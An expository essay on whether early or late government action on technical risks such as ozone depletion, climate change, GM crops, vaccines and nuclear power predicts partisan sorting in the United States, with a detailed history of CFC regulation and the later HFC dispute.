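# When a Technical Risk Enters Politics, and Whether Timing Predicts Partisan Sorting

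## Partisan sorting, and what early and late mean

Partisan sorting happens when supporters of rival parties line up on opposite sides of an issue. Some technical risks have divided parties and others have not, though most of them began as obscure questions for specialists. One possible explanation is whether government took up the risk early or late. The question has become more pressing now that legislatures are writing laws on artificial intelligence (AI), but the evidence comes from older risks, mostly in the United States.

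Five cases supply most of that evidence. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer, and the issue caused no lasting dispute between the American parties. Burning coal, oil and gas warms the climate, and Democrats and Republicans are now very far apart on the issue. Genetically modified (GM) crops have provoked long disputes about safety and labelling that seldom followed party lines. Both American parties supported childhood vaccines for decades, and then the Covid-19 vaccines opened a party divide. Nuclear power carries the risks of reactor accidents and radioactive waste, and Republicans have usually supported it more than Democrats, by a margin that has changed over time.

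### Sorting and polarization

Sorting means that people's opinions match their party more closely than before. Polarization, in the strict sense, means that opinion moves towards opposite extremes, though newspapers tend to use the word for any widening difference between parties. Levendusky (2009) argued in *The Partisan Sort* that Americans had responded to the growing distance between their leaders mostly by sorting. In the 1970s both major parties had strong liberal and conservative wings. A generation later, liberals were overwhelmingly Democrats and conservatives overwhelmingly Republicans, but only a small minority of voters had become more extreme.

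Suppose a country has 100 supporters of Party A and 100 of Party B. A pollster asks all of them whether the government should restrict a chemical, then asks them again ten years later.

| | Party A: yes | Party B: yes | Whole country: yes | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First poll | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 100 of 200 | 0 points |
| Second poll | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 | 60 points |

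The party gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of each party's supporters who give the same answer to a question. Here it grows from 0 to 60 while the country remains evenly split. This can happen without anyone holding a stronger opinion in the second poll than in the first. Thirty supporters of Party A may have changed their answer from no to yes while thirty in Party B changed from yes to no. Or everyone may have kept their opinion while thirty opponents of restriction moved from Party A to Party B and thirty proponents moved from B to A. The political scientist Morris Fiorina describes both routes and a third, in which no one changes views or party, but older voters with mixed views die and younger voters with more consistent views replace them. According to the research surveyed in his *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, people change their views to fit their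 party more often than they change party to fit their views, with abortion a possible exception.

A reader learns little from the party gap without the two percentages behind it. If support for restriction had risen from 50 to 90 percent in Party A and from 50 to 60 percent in Party B, the gap would have reached 30 points, even though both parties had moved in the same direction and national support had risen from 50 to 75 percent.

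Polarization can also happen without any sorting. Fiorina illustrates this with an imaginary electorate of 300: 100 Democrats, of whom 70 are liberal and 30 conservative; 100 Republicans, with the proportions reversed; and 100 independents, all moderate. If every moderate turns liberal or conservative and joins a party, each party may end up with 150 members, still divided 70 to 30. No moderates remain, but the gap between the parties in the share of liberals is still 40 points. If instead the moderates stay where they are, and the conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans switch parties, the gap rises to 100 points, while the numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives stay the same.

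American history has real cases of the first kind. Fiorina (2024) points out in *Once More Unto the Breach* that from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, the Democratic Party contained both the voters most opposed to further civil rights and those most in favour, with Republicans in between. The Vietnam War divided Democrats in much the same way. Both disputes led to violence far more often than today's politics does, and comparing party averages would have missed most of the conflict.

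Researchers still dispute whether the American public has polarized as well as sorted. Fiorina argues that it has only sorted, citing surveys in which the shares of people who call themselves liberal, moderate and conservative have barely moved in five decades, while the composition of each party has changed greatly. In 1980 the Democrats had as many conservatives as liberals, but liberals now outnumber conservatives in the party by five to one. Abramowitz (2013), in *What If the Pundits Are Right After All?*, replied that Fiorina's view that polarization is limited to politicians and activists "is far from the consensus view among political scientists". They disagree partly because they define polarization differently. According to *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024), Alan Abramowitz and Kyle Saunders equate it with consistency, the tendency of a person who is liberal on one issue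 to be liberal on others. Fiorina looks at one issue at a time and asks whether the answers have moved to the ends of the scale.

A newer study, *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026), tries to avoid the problem by leaving party out of the measurement. It uses answers to 14 policy questions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, from 1988 to 2024. For each year, an algorithm divided respondents into the two groups whose members answered most alike, regardless of party. The distance between the two groups' average answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, grew from 0.22 to 0.36, with nearly all of the growth between 2008 and 2020. Over the whole period, people in each group also became more likely to identify with the party one would expect, so Young and colleagues conclude that both sorting and a real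 separation of attitudes have occurred.

Fiorina objects that combined measures of this sort can rise because people's views have become more consistent across issues, even if no view has become more extreme. That could account for some of the increase. But if the answers had merely lined up better, disagreement inside each group should have shrunk, and it stayed about level, so some of the separation looks genuine. For a single technical risk, it is enough to distinguish sorting from polarization. A wide party gap is evidence of sorting whether or not the electorate as a whole has polarized, but showing that the risk has polarized voters also requires evidence that opinion on it has moved towards the extremes.

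Outside the United States, too, people can evidently care a great deal about an issue without sorting by party over it. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026) covers 155 countries and measures party sorting as the share of attitude differences within a country that party support accounts for. It compares this with how divided opinion is and with salience, the weight and attention the public gives an issue. All three rise together on only one of its five dimensions of opinion, social liberalism. On economic questions, salience and party sorting are negatively correlated (−0.41). The gap between two parties is harder to use as a measure in countries with many parties, but sorting occurs there too. *Polarization of Climate Politics Results from Partisan Sorting* (2020) attributes the division over climate among Finnish Twitter users to it.

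### Politicians and voters

Sorting can happen among elected politicians, among voters, or among both at different speeds, and researchers observe the two groups in different ways. For politicians, the main evidence is roll-call votes, in which the chamber records each member's vote. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal used these votes to give every member of Congress a score, running roughly from −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. Lewis (2026), in *Polarization in Congress*, measures the distance between the parties as the average Republican score minus the average Democratic score. In the House of Representatives, that distance was 0.40 in 1947 and 1.08 in 2015, according to Brookings' *Political Polarization in Congress and Changing Voting Alignments* (2024). These scores describe politics in general, so studying a particular risk requires looking at votes on bills about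 that risk, and there may be very few of them.

The evidence on voters comes from opinion surveys, and much depends on whom the pollster counts as a party supporter. According to Fiorina, as much as 40 percent of the American electorate claims no party. Many surveys ask these independents which party they feel closer to. Young and colleagues counted those who named a party as its supporters, while other researchers count them as independents. Two polls that use different rules can therefore report different party gaps even if public opinion has not changed.

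Politicians generally sort first. On abortion, Fiorina notes, delegates to the parties' presidential conventions had begun to diverge before the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, but ordinary Democrats and Republicans started to separate only after 1992. Sorting is also stronger among people who are more active in politics. Donors and campaign workers are further apart than strong partisans, who are further apart than weak ones. Sorting remains incomplete among ordinary partisans. About a quarter of Republicans still say that abortion should always be a woman's choice, according to Fiorina's 2024 figures, and about a quarter of Democrats oppose stricter gun laws.

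The delay makes it easy to misjudge whether an issue has sorted by party. A 1980 poll of voters on abortion would have shown little partisan difference, even though the issue was already dividing the parties' activists. If voters show no party gap on a technical risk, the issue may have escaped sorting, or politicians may have only just begun to disagree about it. A single poll cannot distinguish the two. The reverse mistake is to infer from a party-line vote in Congress that the public is also divided.

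### The risk and the remedy

Supporters of different parties may disagree about whether a danger exists, or agree that it does but disagree about what government should do. If 70 percent of each party's supporters call a chemical dangerous, but 80 percent of one party's supporters and 30 percent of the other's want to ban it, the parties do not differ on the risk but are 50 points apart on the remedy. Reporting only one of these results would be misleading.

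Early American nuclear policy followed a somewhat similar pattern, though the agreement concerned a goal rather than a danger. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock 2010), written for the federal nuclear regulator, describes a broad political consensus by 1954 that the country should develop civilian nuclear energy, but disagreement over how to do it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then in charge, wanted private companies to build the plants with government help. The Democratic majority on the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC wanted a larger role for government. In 1956, two committee members, Chet Holifield and Albert Gore, introduced a bill that would have required the AEC to build six pilot plants itself, which Congress narrowly defeated. A historian who looked only at that vote could easily mistake a dispute about public and private enterprise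 for one about reactor safety.

Laws on AI companion chatbots, programs that imitate a friend or partner, offer a recent parallel. US state legislators introduced more than 100 bills on them in 2026 and had enacted 14 by about the middle of the year, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Both parties have made the subject a priority. Most of the new laws require a warning that the chatbot is not human and require operators to address self-harm and sexual content involving minors. The parties agree that there is a danger to children but differ over age checks and parental supervision, and Republican-backed bills more often contain the stronger rules on these.

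Disagreement over policy tools can start a deeper conflict. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which combines a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, treats competing definitions of the problem and preferences about policy tools as two separate triggers of partisanship. If that is right, agreement that a risk exists only partly protects the issue from becoming partisan, since a proposal to tax or forbid something can bring in the parties' older disputes about the size of government. An early hearing about a danger may therefore affect the parties quite differently from an early law against it.

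### Early compared with what?

A risk enters politics when national government first acts on it through hearings, laws, treaties or regulation. Whether that moment counts as early or late can depend on which event it is measured against. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen developed genetic engineering in 1973, and in 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg publicly warned that some experiments with recombined DNA might be hazardous. The federal government set up its framework for regulating biotechnology in 1986, and the first GM produce, a tomato, went on sale in 1994, according to the US Food and Drug Administration's timeline, *Science and History of GMOs and Other Food Modification Processes*. The framework was therefore late relative to the warning, which came twelve years before it, but early relative to the tomato, which came eight years after.

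Four reference points are, or should be, in common use. The first is the first scientific warning, since a government cannot act on a danger that nobody has described. This can be hard to date. F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina published their warning about CFCs in *Nature* in 1974, but Rowland (1987) recalls that two other researchers, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, had already found the ozone-destroying chain reaction of chlorine in 1973 and had not yet published it. The first climate warning is even harder to date. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal would warm the earth, but he thought the warmth would be welcome. A scientific panel advising President Lyndon Johnson described possible harm in 1965, so that is the better date for a warning.

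From a technology's first commercial use, companies, workers and customers have something to lose if it is restricted. DuPont introduced the CFC refrigerant Freon in December 1930 (Phillips, *Du Pont Introduces Freon*). By the early 1970s the world was producing nearly a million tons of CFCs a year (Jacobsen, *Chlorofluorocarbons and Ozone Depletion*, a lesson plan for the American Chemical Society). A regulator who took up ozone in 1974 was therefore early relative to the science, but more than forty years after Freon's introduction. The corresponding date for climate change is much earlier. People sold coal as a fuel long before modern parties existed, and even the steam engine that Thomas Newcomen built to pump water from a mine dates from 1712.

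Wide public attention matters because a party has little to gain from taking a position on something voters have never heard of. That attention can come almost immediately after the warning or decades later. The *Nature* paper on CFCs "had passed almost unnoticed", in Rowland's words, until a press conference at a meeting of the American Chemical Society in September 1974 brought coverage across the country. By late October the National Academy of Sciences had convened a panel to judge how urgent the problem was. Climate change did not get wide attention until 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee during a hot, dry summer that global warming had begun.

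Public attention to GM food came after the product went on sale. Opponents appeared on American television in 1993, but Retro Report, a documentary news producer, found that they made little impression on shoppers when the GM tomato arrived the next year. A timeline in the trade magazine Delicious Living dates the surge of public concern in Europe to 1999. In 2000 StarLink, a GM corn that regulators had approved only for animal feed, turned up in food for people. That makes 2000 a reasonable date for the start of widespread attention in the United States, though the evidence is thinner than it is for ozone.

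General party conflict, the last of the four, describes the political surroundings, whereas the others describe the risk. A risk that arrives while the parties often vote together may be received differently from one that arrives when they oppose each other on most things. By this measure, a risk is early if it reaches the public before the parties have moved far apart.

The table gives one date per case in each column. The last column uses the distance between the parties' average scores in the House, calculated from the Brookings figures for the two-year Congress when the case drew wide public attention.

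| Case | First scientific warning | First commercial use | First wide public attention | General party conflict at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 1974 | 1930 | 1974 | 0.51 (1973–74) |
| Climate change | 1965 | 1712 | 1988 | 0.61 (1987–88) |
| GM crops | 1974 | 1994 | 2000 | 0.87 (1999–2000) |
| Vaccines (measles, mumps and rubella) | 1998 | 1971 | 1998 | 0.85 (1997–98) |
| Nuclear power | 1957 | 1957 | 1979 | 0.51 (1979–80) |

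Nuclear power comes first and the vaccine last when the cases are ordered by first warning. Ordering them by first commercial use puts climate change first and GM crops last. Ozone depletion was the first to gain public attention, although scientists warned about it after they had warned about nuclear power and climate change. Scientists warned about ozone depletion and GM crops in the same year, but the first sales were 64 years apart and public attention came 26 years apart. Neither produced a party divide like the one over climate. Counting from the warning makes them two similar cases with similar results. Counting from public attention makes them an early case and a late case with similar results, which is awkward for a theory that timing predicts partisan sorting.

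The last two columns put the cases in the same order because the distance between the parties in the House grew with every new Congress from 1977 to 2015. Risks that became prominent later therefore did so when the parties were more divided, and with only five cases it is hard to separate the effect of the date from the effect of the division. Party unity votes, in which most Democrats oppose most Republicans, give a different order. In the Brookings tables, they made up 29 percent of House roll calls in 1974, 47 percent in both 1979 and 1988, 56 percent in 1998, and 43 percent in 2000. By this measure, Congress was less divided when GM crops reached the public than when climate change did. The distance score is probably the better guide, because it is steadier and the yearly share of party unity votes depends heavily on which bills come to a vote.

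Vaccines fit the scheme badly. The row in the table covers the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, which US regulators licensed in 1971. Its "first scientific warning" is a 1998 paper in *The Lancet* by the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues, which suggested a link with autism. The warning was false. Later research found no such link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. Other vaccines would give very different rows. Edward Jenner published his work on smallpox vaccination in 1798. Regulators approved the vaccine against the human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer, in 2006, when the House distance stood at 0.97. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached Americans in December 2020. A vaccine is also itself a remedy, and people who argue about one may have in mind the risk of the disease, the risk of the injection, or a rule that makes it compulsory.

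Nuclear power is hard for almost the opposite reason, because several of its dates fall together and the government was involved before any of them. In March 1957 the AEC gave Congress a study of the worst accident it could imagine, which estimated three thousand deaths and $7 billion in damage. That July a reactor in California became the first in the country to supply power to the commercial grid, and the first commercial plant, Dresden, began commercial operation in October 1960. These dates come from the timeline of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work. Wide attention to the danger of reactors is usually dated from March 1979, when the worst accident in American nuclear history happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. But the public had known what atomic energy could do since August 1945. Counting from then, nuclear power received public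 attention earliest of the five, at a time when the parties in Congress were much closer together.

The federal government had created the AEC in 1946, eleven years before the accident study, and a law that year barred private companies from commercial use of atomic energy. When Congress opened the field to private firms in 1954, it told the AEC both to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock judge that these duties were incompatible in a single agency and gradually damaged its credibility on safety. Measured in years, this was very early action on a risk, but much of the government's work was helping the industry to grow.

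There are three views on whether timing explains why some risks lead to partisan sorting and others do not. The early-protects view is that early government action reduces later sorting, because the parties can settle on a policy before either has a reason to oppose it. The early-divides view is that early political attention increases later sorting, because it ties the issue to a party before most people have formed an opinion on it. The timing-is-secondary view is that costs, interests, party leaders and the state of the party system explain sorting better than timing does.

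## The view that early action keeps a risk out of party conflict: ozone depletion

According to the early-protects view, voters have no party position on a risk that is still obscure, because no party leader has given them one. Companies have invested little in the technology, so a restriction costs them little and they have less reason to lobby against it. Leaders can bargain with the other party without angering supporters who have never heard of the subject. A law passed in these conditions gives an agency duties and staff, and some businesses pay to comply or begin to sell the approved substitute. The agency and these businesses then have a reason to defend the law against repeal.

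Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Few voters had heard of CFCs in 1974, but the industry that made them was more than forty years old. A law with loyal defenders may last for decades while voters divide over it by party, so a policy's survival does not prove that voters have not sorted by party over the risk.

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar of technology policy David Collingridge, describes the main difficulty with acting early. While a technology is young, a government could easily change its course, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called Collingridge's dilemma. It supports the early-protects view, since delay gives opponents time to grow rich and organized. It is also an objection to that view, because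 a government that acts early has little evidence and may restrict something harmless. The people harmed by the restriction will remember, and if most of them support the same party, a premature rule could start the conflict it was meant to prevent. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

### The spray-can ban

Ozone depletion is the best case for the view that early action keeps a risk out of party conflict. According to *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*, the subject entered American politics in the early 1970s, during the debate over building a commercial fleet of supersonic airliners, whose exhaust some scientists thought would damage the ozone layer. After Rowland and Molina published their warning about CFCs in 1974, attention moved to aerosol spray cans, which then accounted for about half of the CFCs used worldwide.

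Spray cans were also the easiest use of CFCs to give up. NJIT's chronology *Additional Dates of Interest* records that in June 1975 Oregon became the first state to ban CFCs in them, and Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosols, announced that it would stop using the chemicals. According to SC Johnson's own history of the company, its scientists replaced CFCs with propane and isobutane, which were among the cheapest gases available, and the change eventually saved millions of dollars. The company has an interest in telling this story, but the low price of the substitutes helps explain why the ban that followed caused so little trouble.

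The federal government moved more slowly. A task force put off a decision until the National Academy of Sciences reported, and in July 1975 the Consumer Product Safety Commission turned down environmental lawyers who wanted it to act, saying there was too little evidence. The Academy's September 1976 report endorsed the theory but advised postponing regulation. A month later, under the Republican president Gerald Ford, the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a phase-out anyway. Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977. According to *Ozone Depletion Revisited*, by the law professor Rabin, the amendments told the EPA to sponsor research, report back, and regulate unreasonable dangers to the ozone layer. In 1978, under the Democrat Jimmy Carter, the government banned nonessential uses of CFCs in aerosols.

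Nobody had yet detected any loss of ozone. The ban rested on Rowland and Molina's predictions, according to *International Agreements on CFC Usage*, a set of lecture slides from Western Oregon University. This was early action in the sense that matters to Collingridge, because the harm was still theoretical. Politicians of both parties were involved in it, which fits the claim that leaders can compromise while an issue is new.

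The claim about investment fits less well, since companies had by then built refrigerators, air conditioners and many other products around CFCs. The spray-can ban cost little because another gas could replace them. In 1978 the government did not restrict CFCs in uses where substitutes were harder to find, such as refrigeration. An older technology with a good substitute may be easier to restrict than a newer one without, and counting years from first commercial use does not account for whether a substitute exists.

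### Why industry came round

International talks began slowly. The European Community agreed on voluntary limits in 1979, and the United Nations Environment Programme set up a working group in 1981. In March 1985 twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention, which promised cooperation on research but set no limits on CFCs. *Ozone and CFC’s*, a University of Leicester course chronology, lists these dates. Two months later, *Nature* published measurements by Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey showing a deep loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. The treaty was therefore signed shortly before the most alarming evidence was published, and all of the binding limits came after that evidence.

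DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, refused for years to admit that there was a problem, according to NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion*. In 1986 its executives came out in favour of international limits, and in March 1988 they announced that the company would stop making CFCs. Kevin Fay, who represented an alliance of 250 companies, later told Congress that companies had believed in 1980 that rigorous science would disprove the theory, but changed their view after taking part in an international scientific assessment in 1986. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), a history of the treaty, Edward Parson argues that such assessments changed the behaviour of governments and companies in a way that the same findings, scattered through journals, had not.

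The 1977 law gave the companies another reason to support a treaty. State Department officials warned in 1987 that if the talks failed, the courts would probably force the EPA to cut American production alone, which would hurt American industry while its foreign competitors carried on, according to declassified records in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). A treaty would bind those competitors too. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, similarly argues that the treaty exported to the rest of the world a level of protection that the United States already enforced at home. In the ozone case, this best supports the claim that early law reshapes later politics, because a statute passed when the science was uncertain made a treaty attractive ten years later to the companies that the treaty would restrict.

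### The dispute inside the Reagan administration

Leaders of the governing party still disagreed sharply. When formal negotiations opened in December 1986, the State Department and the EPA wanted to cut CFCs by 95 percent. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and officials from Commerce, Agriculture and the White House budget office opposed this. The two sides argued in the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee under Attorney General Edwin Meese. In February 1987 Paul Gigot, a White House fellow, asked in a memo whether the administration had ever decided that the science justified a phase-down, and complained that Reagan risked "being allied with Germany's Green Party". By the spring the argument had narrowed to the size of the cut. Both sides could accept a freeze followed by a 20 percent reduction, but Hodel's allies resisted a further 30 percent.

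Hodel then suggested to the council that the government might instead encourage people to protect themselves with hats, sunglasses and sun cream. The Los Angeles Times article *Suggests Wearing Hats, Sunscreen Instead of Saving Ozone Layer* reported that several environmental groups called for Hodel's resignation, conservationists called the idea the "Ray-Ban Plan", and a White House official said it was "not a serious option". Hodel's spokesman described it as one of several options that the president ought to see. An aide asked why Reagan should be boxed into a choice that "conflicts with the Administration's philosophy". Hodel's camp also disputed the science, but the aide's objection was to the remedy. Many Republicans could have shared that objection, so the makings of a party conflict already existed in 1987.

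The president's Council of Economic Advisers, which had at first been sceptical of regulation, produced an analysis in May that weakened Hodel's position. The council estimated that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would avoid about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits exceeding costs by roughly 100 to 1. Cutting another 30 percent would save 78,700 more lives and also appeared to be worth its cost. The estimates left out cataracts and non-fatal skin cancers, and including them would have strengthened the case for the cuts.

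On June 18 the council met with Reagan, who wrote in his diary that morning, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gave most of the credit in his book *Ozone Diplomacy* to the private interventions of Secretary of State George Shultz. The National Security Archive adds the economists' figures, and notes that conservatives in the administration were weak that month because of congressional hearings on the Iran-Contra scandal. The White House deliberately did not publicize the decision. That may have helped to keep the issue out of party politics, since Republican voters had read about Hodel's hats but had no signal from Reagan that they ought to oppose a treaty. (A public quarrel between the president and the party's conservatives might have been harder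 to contain.)

Early action had improved the odds of a strong treaty, mostly by shifting industry's position. But thirteen years after the first warning, and nine after the spray-can ban, the outcome still depended on one president's decision.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987, and Reagan (1987) sent it to the Senate that December. The Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0 on March 14, 1988 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 467*). Two years later Congress added a section on ozone, Title VI, to the Clean Air Act as part of a larger bill that passed the House by 401 to 25. Benedick thought the ozone case showed that governments can act on other global dangers before the science is complete, if scientists are at the centre of the talks and the public is well informed.

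### The attempt to undo the phase-out in 1995

The treaty's members could tighten or loosen its limits in response to new evidence, as Collingridge would have wanted. In 1992 they moved the deadline for ending CFC production in rich countries from 2000 to the end of 1995. Shortly before the new deadline, some Republicans tried to stop the phaseout.

Republicans had just won the House of Representatives for the first time in forty years, and Tom DeLay, a former pest exterminator from Texas, was their majority whip. In January 1995 DeLay introduced a bill with one provision, the repeal of Title VI (U.S. House of Representatives, *H. R. 475*, 1995). John Doolittle of California proposed a milder bill that would have delayed the ban until 2000 (The Spokesman-Review, *Delaying Cfc Ban Considered*). According to Houston Press' *The Exterminator*, DeLay called ozone depletion a "media scare" at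 a hearing on September 20. When Lynn Rivers, a Democrat on the committee, held up the main international scientific report on the subject and asked why he had not read it, DeLay had little answer. He also dismissed the committee that gave Rowland and Molina a Nobel Prize that year as Swedish environmental extremists.

Dana Rohrabacher, the Republican who chaired the hearing, concentrated on the decision to bring the deadline forward. He, DeLay and Doolittle blamed that decision on a February 1992 press release in which NASA had warned of a possible ozone hole over the Northern Hemisphere. No such hole appeared that spring. Robert Watson, a White House science official, replied that the release had contained no error and that hundreds of scientists, some of them former sceptics, had reviewed the evidence behind the policy. AIP's *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (1995)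 reports the exchange, which illustrates the objection from Collingridge's dilemma that a government acting on forecasts will sometimes act on one that does not come true, and its opponents can then use that forecast against the whole policy.

State legislators in Arizona and Texas also took up bills against the federal ban. An aide to the Texas bill's sponsor admitted that it would have little practical effect and that the message mattered more, according to *Freon Easy* in Phoenix New Times. Sue Gerard, a moderate Arizona Republican who often opposed her party's conservatives, voted for her state's bill. "I can't argue the science," she said, but she objected to how Washington had gone about the ban.

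The bills in Congress failed, and production of CFCs for most uses ended on schedule, partly because Republicans were divided. Sherwood Boehlert, a Republican from New York, told the hearing that policymakers had to "go with the best available science at the time". He was also a leader of the 30 to 40 Republicans who resisted the wider campaign to cut back the EPA's powers, a group DeLay called "greenies". Industry also played a part. Fay, speaking for the companies, told the same hearing why they had come to accept the danger. By then chemical companies were selling substitutes, and a reprieve for CFCs would have undercut them.

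The early-protects view predicts that a law will create defenders of this kind, and in 1995 it did. The view also implies that leaders will have little reason to reopen a question both parties have settled, but the third-ranking Republican in the House was calling the science a scare eight years after a Republican president approved the treaty.

### What voters thought about ozone

The evidence on voters supports the early-action view less strongly than the votes in Congress do. Gallup polls Americans every spring on how much they personally worry about a list of environmental problems. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) compared the 1990, 2000 and 2010 answers on six problems that appeared in all three polls, including air pollution, toxic waste and global warming but not ozone. In 1990, Democrats and Republicans barely differed on any of the six. Guber added the six answers into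 a scale from 0 to 18 and estimated that a liberal Democrat scored about 1 point higher that year than a conservative Republican of the same age, income and education. By 2010 the difference was about 4.5 points.

Even if voters had no party gap on ozone in 1990, it would be hard to credit the treaty, because they also had no gap on global warming, which had no treaty. More likely, party affiliation had little influence on how much people worried about the environment. Earlier research that Guber cited had reached the same conclusion, although members of Congress were already split by party in votes on environmental bills.

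In later polls, Gallup (2006) found Republicans much less likely than Democrats to worry about damage to the ozone layer and the other problems on its list. The following year it found Democrats more likely to worry a great deal about all ten problems, including ozone. By then rich countries had phased out CFCs about ten years earlier, and few politicians were still talking about the phase-out. Voters seem to have sorted by party on the environment in general, and on ozone as part of it. Worry is an imperfect measure, because someone who does not worry about ozone may believe, perhaps correctly, that the treaty has solved the problem. Still, if early action had protected ozone from sorting, one would expect a smaller gap on ozone than on other problems, and early action evidently did not remove the gap altogether.

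### Settled early, or simply finished?

A simpler explanation for the long quiet after 1995 is that the work was done. Companies had stopped making CFCs, and people had found that their new refrigerators worked just as well, so nobody had a cost to complain about. On this explanation, early government action was not what kept the issue out of party conflict. The timing of the 1995 revolt fits, since it came in the last year before the ban, when car owners faced higher prices for refrigerant, and disappeared once the ban took effect.

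Both explanations may be partly right, because an early start is one reason the work was finished before the parties in Congress had moved as far apart as they are now. But they predict different responses to a new treaty requirement. Both parties should support it if early agreement created a lasting habit of cooperation, but it should divide them if the issue had only dropped out of debate, because there would be costs to argue about again.

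Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs, provide a test of this view. They do almost no damage to ozone, but as greenhouse gases they can be thousands of times as powerful as carbon dioxide. In 2016, at a meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to reduce them. In 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which cuts HFCs in the United States on the same schedule, and President Donald Trump signed it. The only remaining step was for the Senate to approve the treaty amendment.

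The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment on September 21, 2022, by 69 votes to 27, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record (2022). All 48 Democrats and allied independents who voted supported it. Republicans split 21 to 27 against, leaving a party gap of 56 points, compared with none in 1988. The roll call narrowly counts as a party unity vote. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, voted for the amendment, and John Thune, who later succeeded him, voted against it.

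The vote probably had more to do with climate than with ozone. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called ratification and the Inflation Reduction Act, a climate and tax law passed the month before, the strongest "one-two punch against climate change" that any Congress had delivered. Some Republicans also objected to China's status under the treaty as a developing country. The Senate adopted an amendment on that point, which the floor manager credited to Mike Lee and Dan Sullivan, but both then voted against ratification. Because the AIM Act already required the cuts, a senator could vote no without changing what companies had to do.

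Still, 21 Republicans voted for a measure that the Democratic leader was presenting as climate policy, although none had voted for the Inflation Reduction Act. The ozone treaty's history may have helped, as may the prospect of exports for American manufacturers, which supporters stressed in the debate. The vote therefore partly supports each explanation. It was more bipartisan than votes on climate legislation usually are, but much less so than the Senate's 1988 vote.

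### Ozone and HFC rules in 2026

The original policy on CFCs is secure. A scientific assessment in 2022 found the ozone layer on course to recover within decades, and the rules that the EPA changed in 2026 concern HFCs. The dispute over HFCs has grown. On May 21, 2026, Trump announced a delay to rules that the Biden administration had written in 2023 under the AIM Act. Chemnick (2026), in *Trump punts climate rule in hopes of lowering food prices*, notes that Trump presented the rules as a Biden mandate, though Trump himself had signed the AIM Act.

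The old rules would have limited new supermarket refrigeration to gases with a global warming potential (warming effect compared with the same weight of carbon dioxide) of at most 150 or 300, depending on the size of the system. The new deadline for meeting those limits is January 2032, and until then the limit is 1,400, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The administration estimated savings of more than $2.4 billion. About $900 million of that comes from the final rule, and EPA (2026) attributes the rest to a separate proposal to exempt refrigerated trucks from leak repair rules.

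The loudest opposition has come from business. The Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, the group that Fay represented in 1995, supports the AIM Act, and its director, John Hurst, disputed that food would get cheaper. He argued that letting stores keep buying equipment that needs HFCs will raise HFC prices, because other EPA rules are still cutting the supply. In June, trade groups for the cooling industry sued to keep the original deadlines, and one called the change "legally flawed, economically reckless" (Slone (2026), in *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). Environmental lawyers and several state attorneys general sued in July (Gray (2026), in *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback*).

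These companies are behaving as the early-protects view predicts. They spent money because of a law and now defend it, even against a Republican president who claims to be relieving them of a burden. Not every company has the same interest, though. Supermarkets that had yet to replace their equipment welcomed the delay, and Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer that Vice President JD Vance visited in 2025, is suing the EPA for not going far enough, according to McKenna's *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (2026).

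The AIM Act itself remains in force. In June the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the EPA's programme under it (Kurt (2026), in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*), and when the EPA announced the delay, it accepted that it must meet the law's requirements until Congress changes them. A president who wanted to end the HFC phase-down altogether would need the votes of both chambers, which DeLay could not get for CFCs in 1995.

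## The view that early attention can divide the parties: the HPV vaccine

Supporters of the early-divides and early-protects views agree that voters have no opinion on a new risk, but they draw opposite conclusions. Supporters of the early-divides view argue that people who have never heard of a virus or a chemical cannot weigh the evidence about it, so they look at who is talking about it and what those people want done. If the first prominent sponsors belong to one political camp, or the first proposed remedy offends the other, the subject becomes political before anyone has explained it calmly. A doctor who explains it later has to persuade people who already associate it with their opponents.

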